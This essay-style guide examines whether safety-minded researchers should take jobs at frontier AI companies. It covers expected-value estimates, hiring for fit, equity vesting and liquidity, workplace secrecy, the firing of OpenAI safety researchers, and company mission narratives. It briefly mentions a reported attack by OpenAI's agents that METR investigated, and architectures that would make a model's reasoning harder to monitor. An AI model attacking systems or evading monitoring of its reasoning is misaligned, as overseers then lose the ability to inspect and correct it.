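He expects to do 1.6 units of good a year at the company while his reasons for joining hold. They could lapse if managers moved his team to product work, or if he gradually stopped caring about the work he came to do. He thinks his work would then do slight harm, worth −0.5 units a year, mainly by making launches look safer than they are. He puts the chance of a lapse at 20 per cent in each year after the first.

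The chances that his reasons still hold in years one to four are then 100, 80, 64 and 51 per cent. These add up to 2.95 good years, which leaves 1.05 bad ones. The company job is worth 2.95 × 1.6 − 1.05 × 0.5, or about 4.2, slightly more than the evaluator job. If the yearly chance of a lapse is 30 per cent instead of 20, the total falls to 3.3 and the evaluator job is clearly better. The two jobs are equal at about 22 per cent. I doubt that anyone can predict their own future commitments precisely enough to tell 20 per cent from 22.

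So far Anders has assumed that he would stay even after his reasons for taking the job had lapsed. If he would instead notice at once and move to the evaluator, the company job is worth 5.8 with a 20 per cent chance of a lapse and 5.5 with a 30 per cent chance. The exact chance therefore matters much less than whether he would really leave. He would probably notice a transfer to product work, but he might not notice that he had stopped caring, because he himself would have changed. If he would notice only half of the lapses, the job is worth about 5.0 at the 20 per cent rate. This is a good argument for settling on exit conditions before starting.

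An opponent of joining would dispute the 1.6, which is meant to be what Anders adds beyond the runner-up. If the runner-up would have done three quarters as well, Anders's whole output would have to be worth 6.4 to leave 1.6. The opponent might also say that his research speeds up the race and subtract 0.7 a year for that. Even in a good year at the company, Anders would then add only 0.9, which is less than he would achieve at the evaluator, so the company job would be the worse choice however promptly he left. Much of the public argument about joining is therefore about whether this number is above or below the value of the alternative, and nobody has measured it.

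### How a company fills up with people who agree

The company is also choosing Anders. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's character comes largely from the people in it. People apply to places that appeal to them (attraction), employers pick applicants who seem to belong (selection), and those who turn out not to belong leave (attrition). The staff become more alike as a result, and Schneider warned that an organisation can end up too uniform to notice that it needs to change.

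In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 think that a certain company is moving too fast. A fifth of these critics (60 people) and two fifths of the others (280) apply. The company hires one in ten of the critics who apply (6) and one in seven of the other applicants (40). Two years later, half of the critics it hired and a quarter of the others have left. Critics made up 30 per cent of the original pool, 13 per cent of the people hired and 9 per cent of those still there. A modest preference at each step for people who get along is enough to produce this result, even if no manager dislikes dissent.

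Jennifer Chatman's 1991 study of 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms shows some of this in real workplaces. She had the auditors rank 54 statements about values by how well they described what they wanted in a firm, had experienced staff rank the same statements to describe their own firm, and measured fit as the correlation between the two. Recruits who fitted well at the start adjusted faster, were more satisfied and stayed longer. Recruits whom the firm had socialised most intensively, through activities such as mentoring and social events, also fitted its values better later on. So a company can shape its employees' values after hiring as well as select for them beforehand, and a critic who gets through the interview may not remain one. The size of the effect may be quite different at an AI company, which, unlike an audit firm, asks recruits to accept a risk of human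 extinction.

In 2005, Amy Kristof-Brown and two colleagues combined the results of 172 studies of fit at work. Fit between person and organisation had a correlation of 0.44 with job satisfaction, 0.51 with commitment to the organisation and −0.35 with intending to quit, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation was only about −0.14 with actually quitting and 0.07 with overall job performance. Many of the studies asked people how well they fitted in, and contented employees tend to say they fit in well. Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that companies that hire for fit get happier and more loyal staff who do their jobs about as well as anyone else.

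That may be a good trade-off for a sales department, but a safety team exists partly to tell managers things they would rather not hear, and a loyal, contented tester may need more evidence than Ruth did before she asks for another six weeks. I think hiring for fit probably screens out some of the dissenters a safety team needs, though no study seems to have tested this at an AI company. The effect also depends on what interviewers mean by fit. An applicant can share a company's belief that AI could be catastrophic and its habit of careful argument, yet think its release schedule reckless. A team could insist on that belief and that habit while deliberately hiring some people who object to the schedule, for instance by asking every applicant to criticise a past launch and rewarding good criticisms. Protecting those people afterwards would be harder, because colleagues eventually stop listening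 to a lone critic who keeps objecting.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is reportedly worried about a different problem with recruits, that new staff are coming for the money and not the mission. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* attributes this to one unnamed source, which is thin evidence for what he thinks and doesn't show how many recruits are like that. The company's growth does make the worry understandable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the company's stock market filing that it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, so at least four in five of the 5,300 joined when it was already famous and valuable.

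People who came for money may not make worse safety staff. They may be less willing to risk their pay by objecting, but they also have less need to believe that the company is saving the world, and may find it easier to admit that a model failed a test. Axios found that leading researchers care about computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as money. A critic of the company can want all three.

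### Warning people before they start

Employers can also tell applicants honestly about a job's downsides before they accept, which psychologists call a realistic job preview. OpenAI gave a very short one when it advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior AI risk post paying $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman called it "a stressful job" and said the new person would jump into the deep end almost immediately, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

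Previews reduce turnover slightly. In a 1985 meta-analysis, Glenn McEvoy and Wayne Cascio found a correlation of about 0.09 between getting a preview and staying in the job. Jean Phillips found a somewhat lower correlation in a larger meta-analysis in 1998. If a fifth of all recruits leave in the first year and half of all recruits get a preview, a correlation of 0.09 means that about 16 per cent of those with a preview leave, against 24 per cent of those without. At 0.05, the figures are 18 and 22 per cent. Later work by David Earnest and colleagues suggests that previews help mainly because recruits come to see the employer as honest.

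Low turnover is an odd goal for safety researchers' job previews. A good preview might persuade someone to turn down a job she shouldn't take, or make her readier to leave when the company breaks a promise. A warning that the work will be stressful also leaves out most of what she needs to know. It would have helped Ruth to know that test windows lasted three weeks, that managers had rejected the last four requests for more time, and that her name would go on the summary. Recruiters rarely volunteer such details. A candidate can ask the same questions of someone in the job and someone who has left it, preferably without a recruiter present, and give the most weight to the points on which they agree.

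### What each role exposes a person to

Someone who works on capabilities is the most directly responsible for making the systems more powerful. If she thinks the race itself is wrong, little in her daily work makes up for her part in it. She may suffer less from being overruled, because nobody expects her to approve launches. Her difficulty is that when she does her job well, she advances the race she objects to. Coxon had this kind of job before he resigned.

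Safety research gives a person a better reason to be at the company, but that reason can change without her job title changing. A manager may move her from a study that could take three years to a defect that must be fixed by Friday. Before accepting, she could ask who chooses her projects, whether she may publish unwelcome results, and what happened to the team's last research project that had no use in a product. She could also check that the job involves safety work, because a company with a safety mission also hires people for other work, such as supporting laptops.

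Evaluators like Ruth work to deadlines and see most clearly the gap between what they found and what the company did. Evaluation is therefore perhaps the role most likely to cause moral distress in Jameton's sense. It can also be the role with the clearest purpose, because evaluators can see whether a result changes a release. Before joining, an evaluator needs to know who may overrule her, and whether the people who decide will get her own words or someone else's summary.

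Policy and communications staff have to speak for the company. Wiblin accuses Anthropic of quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would make it extremely hard for the government to halt dangerous training, with stop orders that expire after 45 days. That is his reading of a leaked text, and Anthropic may read it differently. But a policy researcher who joined because she wanted strong regulation might have to explain such a draft to legislators. She would then be arguing against her own view under her own name, which a colleague in the laboratory can usually avoid. People who write safety documents are in a similar position. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, then resigned because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough, although thezvi notes that he is not especially worried about extinction.

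The choice between working inside and outside a company is also less sharp than it was. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that assessors from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, in a secure environment on its premises. These assessors get some of an employee's access but work for another organisation. The arrangement also has rules on resolving disputes, conflicts of interest and when assessors may publish. An applicant has reason to read these closely, because an assessor who finds something alarming and has to wait to publish it could feel much as Ruth did. Still, I would suggest these jobs first to someone who wants access to the models but objects to the company.

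### Pay, savings and the price of leaving

Pay affects how free a person is to act on her doubts later. NDTV Profit, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's average stock-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee. Such stock vests, meaning that the employee gradually comes to own it as she stays. A common schedule is four years with a one-year "cliff", so that nothing vests for 12 months and then a quarter vests at once. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* uses this schedule as its example, but adds that OpenAI's hiring materials set out no standard award and that employees should go by their own grant documents. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI no longer makes new staff wait six months before any equity vests.

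Suppose Anders takes the company job with an award worth $1.6 million over four years, and the share price stays the same. He starts with $30,000 in savings, adds $4,000 to them each month and spends $7,000 a month.

| | Month 11 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested, with a one-year cliff | $0 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Vested, if shares vest monthly from the start | $366,667 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
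| Lost by leaving, with the cliff | $1,600,000 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Cash savings | $74,000 | $78,000 | $126,000 |
| Months he could live on savings | 10.6 | 11.1 | 18 |

Most of the money in the third row, which he would lose by leaving, is pay for work he hasn't done yet. If he leaves at month 12, he gives up $1.2 million but is free to work elsewhere for the three years it would have taken to earn it, so the loss should be compared with what he could earn elsewhere in that time. If he leaves in month 11, the cliff means he loses about $367,000 that he had in effect already worked for, when he could collect $400,000 by staying quiet for four more weeks. Without the cliff, those four weeks are worth $33,000. Anyone whose doubts become serious in month 11 is therefore likely to find the reasons for waiting until month 12 unusually persuasive, and a company can remove that temptation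 by dropping the cliff.

A rising share price increases the cost of leaving. If the shares triple by month 24, his unvested half is worth $2.4 million, and each further year at the company brings him $1.2 million instead of $400,000. Leaving then would cost him more than ever, even though he has less of the award left to wait for. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of Anthropic's stock options together had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested and roughly $46 billion still depended on their staying.

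Anders also can't spend his vested shares until he can sell them. At month 24 he owns $800,000 of stock. His money lasts more than seven years if he can sell it all and pays 40 per cent tax, but only 18 months if he can't sell any. Staff at private companies have had to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and these sales have conditions. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open only to current and former staff with at least two years' service, who could sell up to a fifth of their shares, up to $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Anders would have qualified at month 24 but not at month 12.

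Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 let staff other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35 per cent after the results for the 2026 financial year. At month 12, 10 per cent of Anders's vested stock would be $40,000, or $24,000 after tax, enough to support him for about three and a half more months. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, after those early windows most employees have to sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must also wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale, so somebody who might want to leave in the spring needs to start arranging the money in the winter. Former employees can also sell in the early windows, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so Anders wouldn't have to stay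 just to sell stock that had already vested.

His spending is the part of this he controls best. If he had let it rise to his full take-home pay of $11,000 a month, he would reach month 24 with only his original $30,000, enough for less than three months. A doubtful recruit would probably be wise to live on what the evaluator would have paid and treat the shares as worthless until she has sold them.

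A candidate should read the remaining terms in the contract before signing, while the company is still trying to recruit her. Besides the vesting dates, she should look for any non-disparagement agreement and ask for the internal whistleblowing policy. Most people inside frontier AI companies don't know whether their employer has one, according to research described in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. The question is routine coming from a candidate, but an employee who asks it in the week of a disputed launch may have to explain why.

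## Working with secrets and restricted information

The evening after Ruth loses the argument over the launch, she can tell her partner she had a bad day. She probably can't tell him the reason, which is that an unreleased model scores worse on hacking tests that look like exams. Her contract, her employer's policies and the rules of each project limit what she may say, and she may not know exactly where the limits are.

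### What staff may not share, and with whom

Frontier AI companies guard their models' designs, or architectures, especially closely. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access to its offices and internal tools as its own employees have. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic said employees should share information with METR, except in categories it thought likely to leak, such as architectures.

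Employees can't always talk freely to each other either. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only people "read in" to a project could see or discuss it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff with clearance for the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with others who had clearance. Both articles relay a single Financial Times report. City AM adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another, so access seems to depend on the project at least as much as on rank, and a research director may know less about a project than its most junior engineer.

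In practice, these restrictions have not always kept projects separate. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from late 2026, says that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on, because most of the code was in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. A researcher may therefore come across information nobody meant her to see, and have to decide quickly what to do about it.

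Some staff have also promised not to criticise their employer. Unlike a duty of secrecy, this promise covers public information. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for life. Several discovered the clause only after Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over military work, mentioned hers to the BBC in October 2026. Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it removed the lifelong term from new recruits' contracts but not from existing ones. One employee doubted that a court would uphold the clause but feared that it would silence colleagues anyway.

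### Good reasons for restricting information

People do try to steal from these companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but he has not yet been convicted. A safety researcher has her own reason to worry about theft, because a thief can remove the safeguards she and her colleagues built into a model. NDTV reports that OpenAI staff had warned for years that security was too lax, and that some concluded managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. A researcher can reasonably want her company to guard its models more closely while being more open about its test results.

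Some findings are also dangerous to publish. If a tester finds questions that get a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, publishing them would help anyone who wanted to make one. She can still report that the weakness exists without giving the questions, or wait to publish them until the company has fixed it, as researchers who find software flaws commonly do. Ruth's finding is much safer to share because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it, and it would be very useful to other evaluators.

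The hardest information to handle is information that matters both commercially and for safety. Suppose a new architecture let a model reason for longer while writing down less for safety researchers to read. It might give the company a lead over its rivals, but it would also make the model harder to monitor. The architecture may really be a trade secret, but outsiders would still need to know about it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that such overlaps between trade secrets and evidence about risk lead to arguments and redactions.

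A stock market listing adds a reason for secrecy unrelated to safety. If an Anthropic employee tells a friend about an unannounced delay and the friend sells shares, both may be in legal trouble.

### Secrets that return outside work

*The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) defines secrecy as the intention to conceal information from someone, which a person can have even when alone. Across its ten studies, which covered more than 13,000 secrets, people's minds wandered to their secrets far more often than they had to hide them from anyone (about twice as often, according to Scientific American). Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) recount that, in an analysis of both frequencies, only how often people thought about their secrets outside conversations predicted lower well-being.

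How a secret comes to mind also seems to affect how people feel. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* describes a 14-day diary study of 240 people and a 7-day study that questioned 207 people during their ordinary activities. People felt worse when a secret came to mind spontaneously, but not when they thought about it deliberately. In the shorter study, they still felt worse about two hours after a spontaneous thought.

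If this holds for Ruth, she will find dinner with friends easier than the drive home. Setting aside half an hour at work to think about the disputed test might then do less harm than having it interrupt her all weekend, but these studies observed people's habits and did not try a remedy. Most of the research also concerns personal secrets, such as an affair, which people choose to keep and often feel ashamed of. Ruth didn't choose to keep hers and may be proud of it. People also dwell on work problems they are free to discuss, so separating the effect of secrecy from that of worry would require comparing testers who found equally alarming results but differed in whether they could talk about them.

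### Isolation, status and meaning

Evidence about secrets kept for an employer is more directly relevant. In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) ran five main studies and two supplementary ones with about 12,000 people. They proposed that keeping such secrets makes work more stressful because people feel isolated, but also more meaningful because they feel important.

In one experiment, 460 employees recalled either a secret they kept for their organisation or one that a co-worker had told them. Those who recalled an organisation's secret reported more isolation and stress, but also more status and meaning. People who had to keep the secret from some colleagues felt about a quarter of a standard deviation more isolated than people who kept it only from outsiders. That comparison was exploratory, but it is directly relevant to tenting. An engineer who can't tell her friends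 about her work can usually still talk to colleagues who know about it, whereas tenting may leave her with only four people to talk to, including her manager.

The effects were much smaller in a survey of about 8,400 US federal employees. Those whose jobs required secrecy scored 0.06 points higher on stress and 0.13 points higher on meaning, both on five-point scales, and the difference in meaning fell to about 0.07 after the psychologists adjusted for seniority and other characteristics. Overall job satisfaction was about the same in both groups. So an ordinary duty of confidentiality probably does little harm on average. But these averages include many people with dull secrets, such as a client's name or next year's budget. They are weak evidence about someone who believes that the public urgently needs to know what she knows. Her secret might add much more stress and much less meaning.

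Isolation also makes it harder to get help. Ruth's oldest friend can see that she is miserable, but he can't tell whether she is overreacting because he doesn't know what she is reacting to. He may offer general encouragement a few times and then stop asking. In *Research*, a short article for managers, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) recommend that managers explain why the secrecy is necessary and emphasise what employees have in common. An explanation would at least help Ruth judge whether she is protecting the public from a dangerous method or the company from embarrassment.

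The feeling of status can also discourage employees from objecting. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, wrote in a text held by the National Security Archive that being trusted with secrets becomes part of a person's identity and is hard to give up. An employee who loves being one of the thirty people who know about a model has another reason to avoid anything that might get her removed from the list, such as objecting to the model.

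### Losing outside criticism

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in the summer of 2026 that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he got permission to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another organisation, and removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. This seems a sensible way to get outside criticism of an idea without revealing the technology behind it.

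In September, OpenAI's security team, investigating a leak to the press, asked Balesni and his colleagues Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. The company said in a statement that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that managers had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian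 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says he received nothing in writing.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, partly because the evidence is itself confidential. OpenAI said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but it did not explain how. For the remaining staff, knowing which conversations are allowed matters more than who is right. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' claim that employees are now unclear where they stand. The three are hardly neutral, but the worry is reasonable. A clear rule, such as one that allows staff to discuss anything except architectures, on approved apps only, lets them talk quite freely within its limits, whereas staff who have to guess will probably avoid many conversations that the company would have allowed.

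Research gets worse when researchers have fewer conversations about it. An outside evaluator might tell Ruth that her exam effect disappears with a larger set of tasks, or that three other models show it too. Without the evaluator, her critics are managers who want to launch and friends on her team who already agree with her. Published evaluations only partly replace these conversations. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI says that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

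### Judging an employer from partial knowledge

Suppose that Ruth reports a worrying result, the launch goes ahead, and nobody tells her why. Beforehand, she thought her managers were equally likely to take such results seriously or ignore them. Suppose also that managers who ignore a result stay silent nine times in ten. In an open company, managers who had found a good answer to her worry would stay silent only one time in ten, so silence should raise her estimate that they ignored her from 50 to 90 per cent. In a company that restricts information about its projects, the answer may lie in a project she isn't allowed to know about, and even conscientious managers might stay silent six times in ten. Silence should then raise her estimate only to 60 per cent.

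The probability would reach about 92 per cent after six such launches if each silence were independent evidence, but a single hidden safeguard could explain all six. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how secrecy weakens an employee's evidence for either condemning her managers or coming to trust them.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of compartmentalisation, the practice of giving people only the information their task requires. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his memoirs that everyone should know what they needed to do their job and nothing else. The Los Alamos laboratory was a partial exception, since its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting where scientists could discuss the project more widely.

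The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the young technicians who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos were not told at first what the numbers were for, and solved only three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they worked through the night, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the technicians had also gained experience, so the figures are a poor measure of how much secrecy had slowed the work. Learning its purpose also made the technicians more enthusiastic about building the bomb, which suggests that openness does not necessarily produce dissent.

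Understanding the weapon fully wasn't enough to judge how the government should use it. Oppenheimer, who had advised on that question, told a security hearing in 1954 that he and his colleagues had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan. A single outside fact could matter a great deal, as it did for Joseph Rotblat, who left after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Ruth similarly knows the model well but little about the rival's launch, the customer contracts or what the board heard.

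The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak in other ways. Many of the project's workers did not know what they were making until newspapers reported the bombing of Hiroshima, whereas everyone at OpenAI knows what it makes and can use most of it at home. AI researchers also move between rival companies and read about their own employer in the news. What they don't know is usually a particular result or decision. The closest parallel today is probably classified military work, where an engineer may spend a year improving a model and have no way of learning how the armed forces use it.

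### Ellsberg's warning

In late 1968 Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the American government, on the Vietnam War. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints a passage from Ellsberg's memoir in which he warns Kissinger about the fifteen or twenty special clearances Kissinger will soon receive. Ellsberg said Kissinger would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without the hidden information. After about two weeks of that, he would think everyone without the clearances was a fool, and it would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong too.

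Ellsberg thought the worst damage would happen in the meantime. Whenever an outsider gave advice, Kissinger would ask himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Answering that question is so tiring that people give up and stop listening. People with secret information also have to mislead outsiders about what they know, so they begin to treat outsiders as people to manage. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

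This is Ellsberg's own memory of a private conversation, published more than thirty years later. *Who Will Tell the People?*, an admiring review of the memoir in The Nation, questions how well he understood his relations with other people. But he admitted to having the habit he described, and he had little reason to invent it.

The habit could easily develop at an AI company. A researcher who has spent a month with an unreleased model hears a professor explain what such systems can't do, and knows he is wrong. After this happens several times, she may stop listening to professors. But her secrets go out of date faster than Kissinger's. Companies often release a model within months, and thousands of outsiders then find things the insiders missed, so she should learn the limits of her knowledge sooner than the two or three years Ellsberg predicted. A researcher whose models are never released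 doesn't get this correction.

Sometimes an insider is also right to discount an outsider. It helps to ask which step of the outsider's argument the confidential information contradicts. Ruth's test results may disprove his claim that no model can find new flaws in software. But they have no bearing on whether a private company should decide how much risk the public must bear, and having access to them gives her no special authority on that question.

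### Whether people who would raise an alarm can see the danger

Someone who joins a company to raise the alarm may be too junior to see the danger. Critics of that plan expect the problem to get worse, because companies know that staff leak and will limit the most important facts to a few senior people, restricting access further as the stakes rise. Some employees already say in private that they would speak out if they saw an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do.

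Some staff who are not executives do see enough. The Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal against more opaque models in an OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, and later discussed his own version with a board member. He and his colleagues knew enough about possible new architectures to object to them. Korbak worked closely on the investigation of a serious incident. These examples may not be typical, though, because people whom the company kept out can't report what they missed.

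The same case supports part of the critics' argument. The researchers knew about architecture, which companies least want outsiders to learn about, and seeing a danger is of limited use to researchers who can't describe it. Employees' access may also shrink. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, so a plan based on what an employee could see that summer may already be out of date.

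An alarm doesn't have to come from one person who knows everything. METR's public report on the attack by OpenAI's agents came from an investigation that OpenAI had authorised. The report shocked people including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later. Someone who wants a job mainly to raise the alarm should ask which projects she would be briefed on, and whether she would see test results for the final version of a model before its release. If the answers are vague, that reason for joining should count for much less.

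### Finding out what one may discuss

Well before the next disputed launch, Ruth can collect her contract, any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement, the terms of her shares, and the policies on outside contact, personal phones and whistleblowing. She should look for the definition of confidential information, any exceptions, and any duties that continue after she leaves.

She can then write down some things that she might want to say in a bad month, from the vague to the specific:

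1. "I'm sleeping badly because of a decision at work."
2. "I asked for more time to test something and they said no."
3. "We're about to release a model that I don't think is safe."
4. "It scores worse on tests that look like exams."

The first is very unlikely to break any agreement, and the last almost certainly reveals confidential information. The two in between are worth asking about. Some points to check also depend on the listener.

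| Listener | Reasonable place to begin | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | How she feels, and what she needs that evening | Whether she may name the project, and whether the partner trades in the company's shares |
| Therapist | The effect on her sleep, guilt and relationships | Whether the employer pays, who can see the notes, and when the therapist must break confidentiality |
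| Lawyer | Her contract and her own legal position | Whether and how she may show the lawyer internal documents |
| Outside colleague | Published work and her general views | Which topics are off limits, which apps she may use, and who has authorised the contact |

A researcher who is unsure what she may disclose should ask her own employment lawyer, because the company's lawyers act for the company. She can bring her contract to the first meeting, leave internal documents at work, and ask how much she may safely explain. The lawyer can also tell her which disclosures the law protects regardless of what the contract says. Classified government work needs separate advice, because a mistake there can be a crime.

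A researcher with questions about the company's rules should ask the company in writing, preferably when she starts a job or joins a project. "May I discuss evaluation methods with METR on Signal if I leave out results and architectures?" is a better question than "May I talk to METR?", because she will know from the answer what she may do. If a manager answers only in conversation, the researcher can email a short summary of what she understood and ask for corrections. Several colleagues could ask together, so that no one person stands out.

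Finally, she should tell the people she relies on that she won't be able to explain some things. Her partner could agree to ask "Do you want company or advice?" instead of "What happened?" She will need to recheck the rules whenever she joins a new project, the company changes its policies, or she starts thinking about leaving.

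## How company language and daily work change commitments

Ruth can't discuss her test results outside the company, so most of the arguments she hears about them come from people who work there. Over a few years, this may change what she believes about the danger or what she is willing to do about it. She also hears the company's mission narrative, its explanation to staff of why their work is good or necessary. Even if it is true, she would want to know whether the evidence persuaded her of it, and whether she would notice if it stopped being true.

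### Two reasons to keep building

Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, partly on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to make sure AI systems smarter than people do what people want. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In an interview that New York Magazine published in October 2026, he compared the two companies' narratives. According to 不懂经, he said that OpenAI stressed the enormous benefits of AI and so found it necessary to play down the most extreme risks. He said Anthropic stressed the danger and relied on a narrative of bad rivals, in which OpenAI and China are irresponsible, so Anthropic has to push ahead.

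Jacob Coxon, who also worked at both companies, drew much the same contrast when he resigned from Anthropic. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Few people have seen both companies from inside, so the two men's agreement is some evidence that the contrast is real. But both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic while models were becoming much more capable, so they may partly be describing a change in mood across the industry.

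The companies' own statements fit Wu's account of Anthropic better than his account of OpenAI. Anthropic's 2023 essay on safety made the case for staying near the frontier, and more recently the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a line that thezvi relays from a critic's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But OpenAI has also discussed extreme risks publicly. In its 2018 charter, it worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", a line quoted in The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Wu may still be right about what people emphasised in the office, which public documents can't show.

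Both narratives can fit almost any news. If the next model looks safe, its benefits are a reason to release it, and if it looks dangerous, the danger is a reason to get there before a worse company does. An employee can check whether her company's narrative has any limits by asking which test result would count against the next launch. Anthropic's stated answer is that nobody should deploy advanced AI if nobody can make it safe. But the critic's list also includes a change in the third version of the company's safety policy, which dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

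### Ants and moral debt

Coxon told New York Magazine that Anthropic's staff argue a great deal, often in long written essays, and will quickly move to a lower-status job that interests them less if the mission needs it. They call themselves "ants". The Week's *Anthropic* confirms the nickname, which may just be a pun on the company's name. The willingness to switch jobs is more important. Most employers would welcome it, but it carries a risk for a safety researcher, because someone who joined to do one particular kind of work may agree to give it up out of the same loyalty that brought her there.

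Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and had talked with people at Anthropic since its founding, described the reasoning he kept hearing as "moral debt". Under this reasoning, a company first gathers power and credibility, then uses them to do good, such as by getting a sensible law passed. Because it gains that power by advancing technology it considers dangerous, the harm comes before the promised good. According to The Week, a former employee told the Washington Post that many at Anthropic think it is "responsible" for the company to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

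Adding risk now to gain influence that could reduce it later can be sensible, but it depends on how much risk is added and when the influence is used. Suppose that a company adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe in every year that it advances the frontier, and that it can use its influence once, to get a law that removes four points. If it does so after two years, the world is two points safer than if the company had never existed. After four years it breaks even, and after six it has made the world two points less safe. Its influence keeps growing, so there is always a respectable argument for waiting another year. This example assumes that the company causes the yearly increase. If a rival would have added the same point anyway, the company has added no net risk, and even a late law makes the world safer. Anthropic's narrative therefore relies heavily on its claim about rivals,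 and that claim deserves more checking than the rest.

Anthropic has arguably begun to repay some of this debt. Replying to the critic, Dario Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, including supporting a California safety law, delaying the model Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and falling out with the American defence department. thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. An employee who accepts the idea of a debt could keep a similar list, with dates, and check whether the sacrifices are growing as fast as the company.

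### Arguing oneself into agreement

Suppose Ruth thinks a three-week test is too short, but at her manager's request she writes a paragraph explaining to customers why it was enough. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that she will feel uncomfortable because her behaviour conflicts with her belief. She can't take the paragraph back once customers have read it, so the easiest way to feel better is to decide that three weeks is not so bad. The pressure to change her mind should be greatest if she felt free to refuse and had little outside reason to agree, because then she can't tell herself that somebody made her do it.

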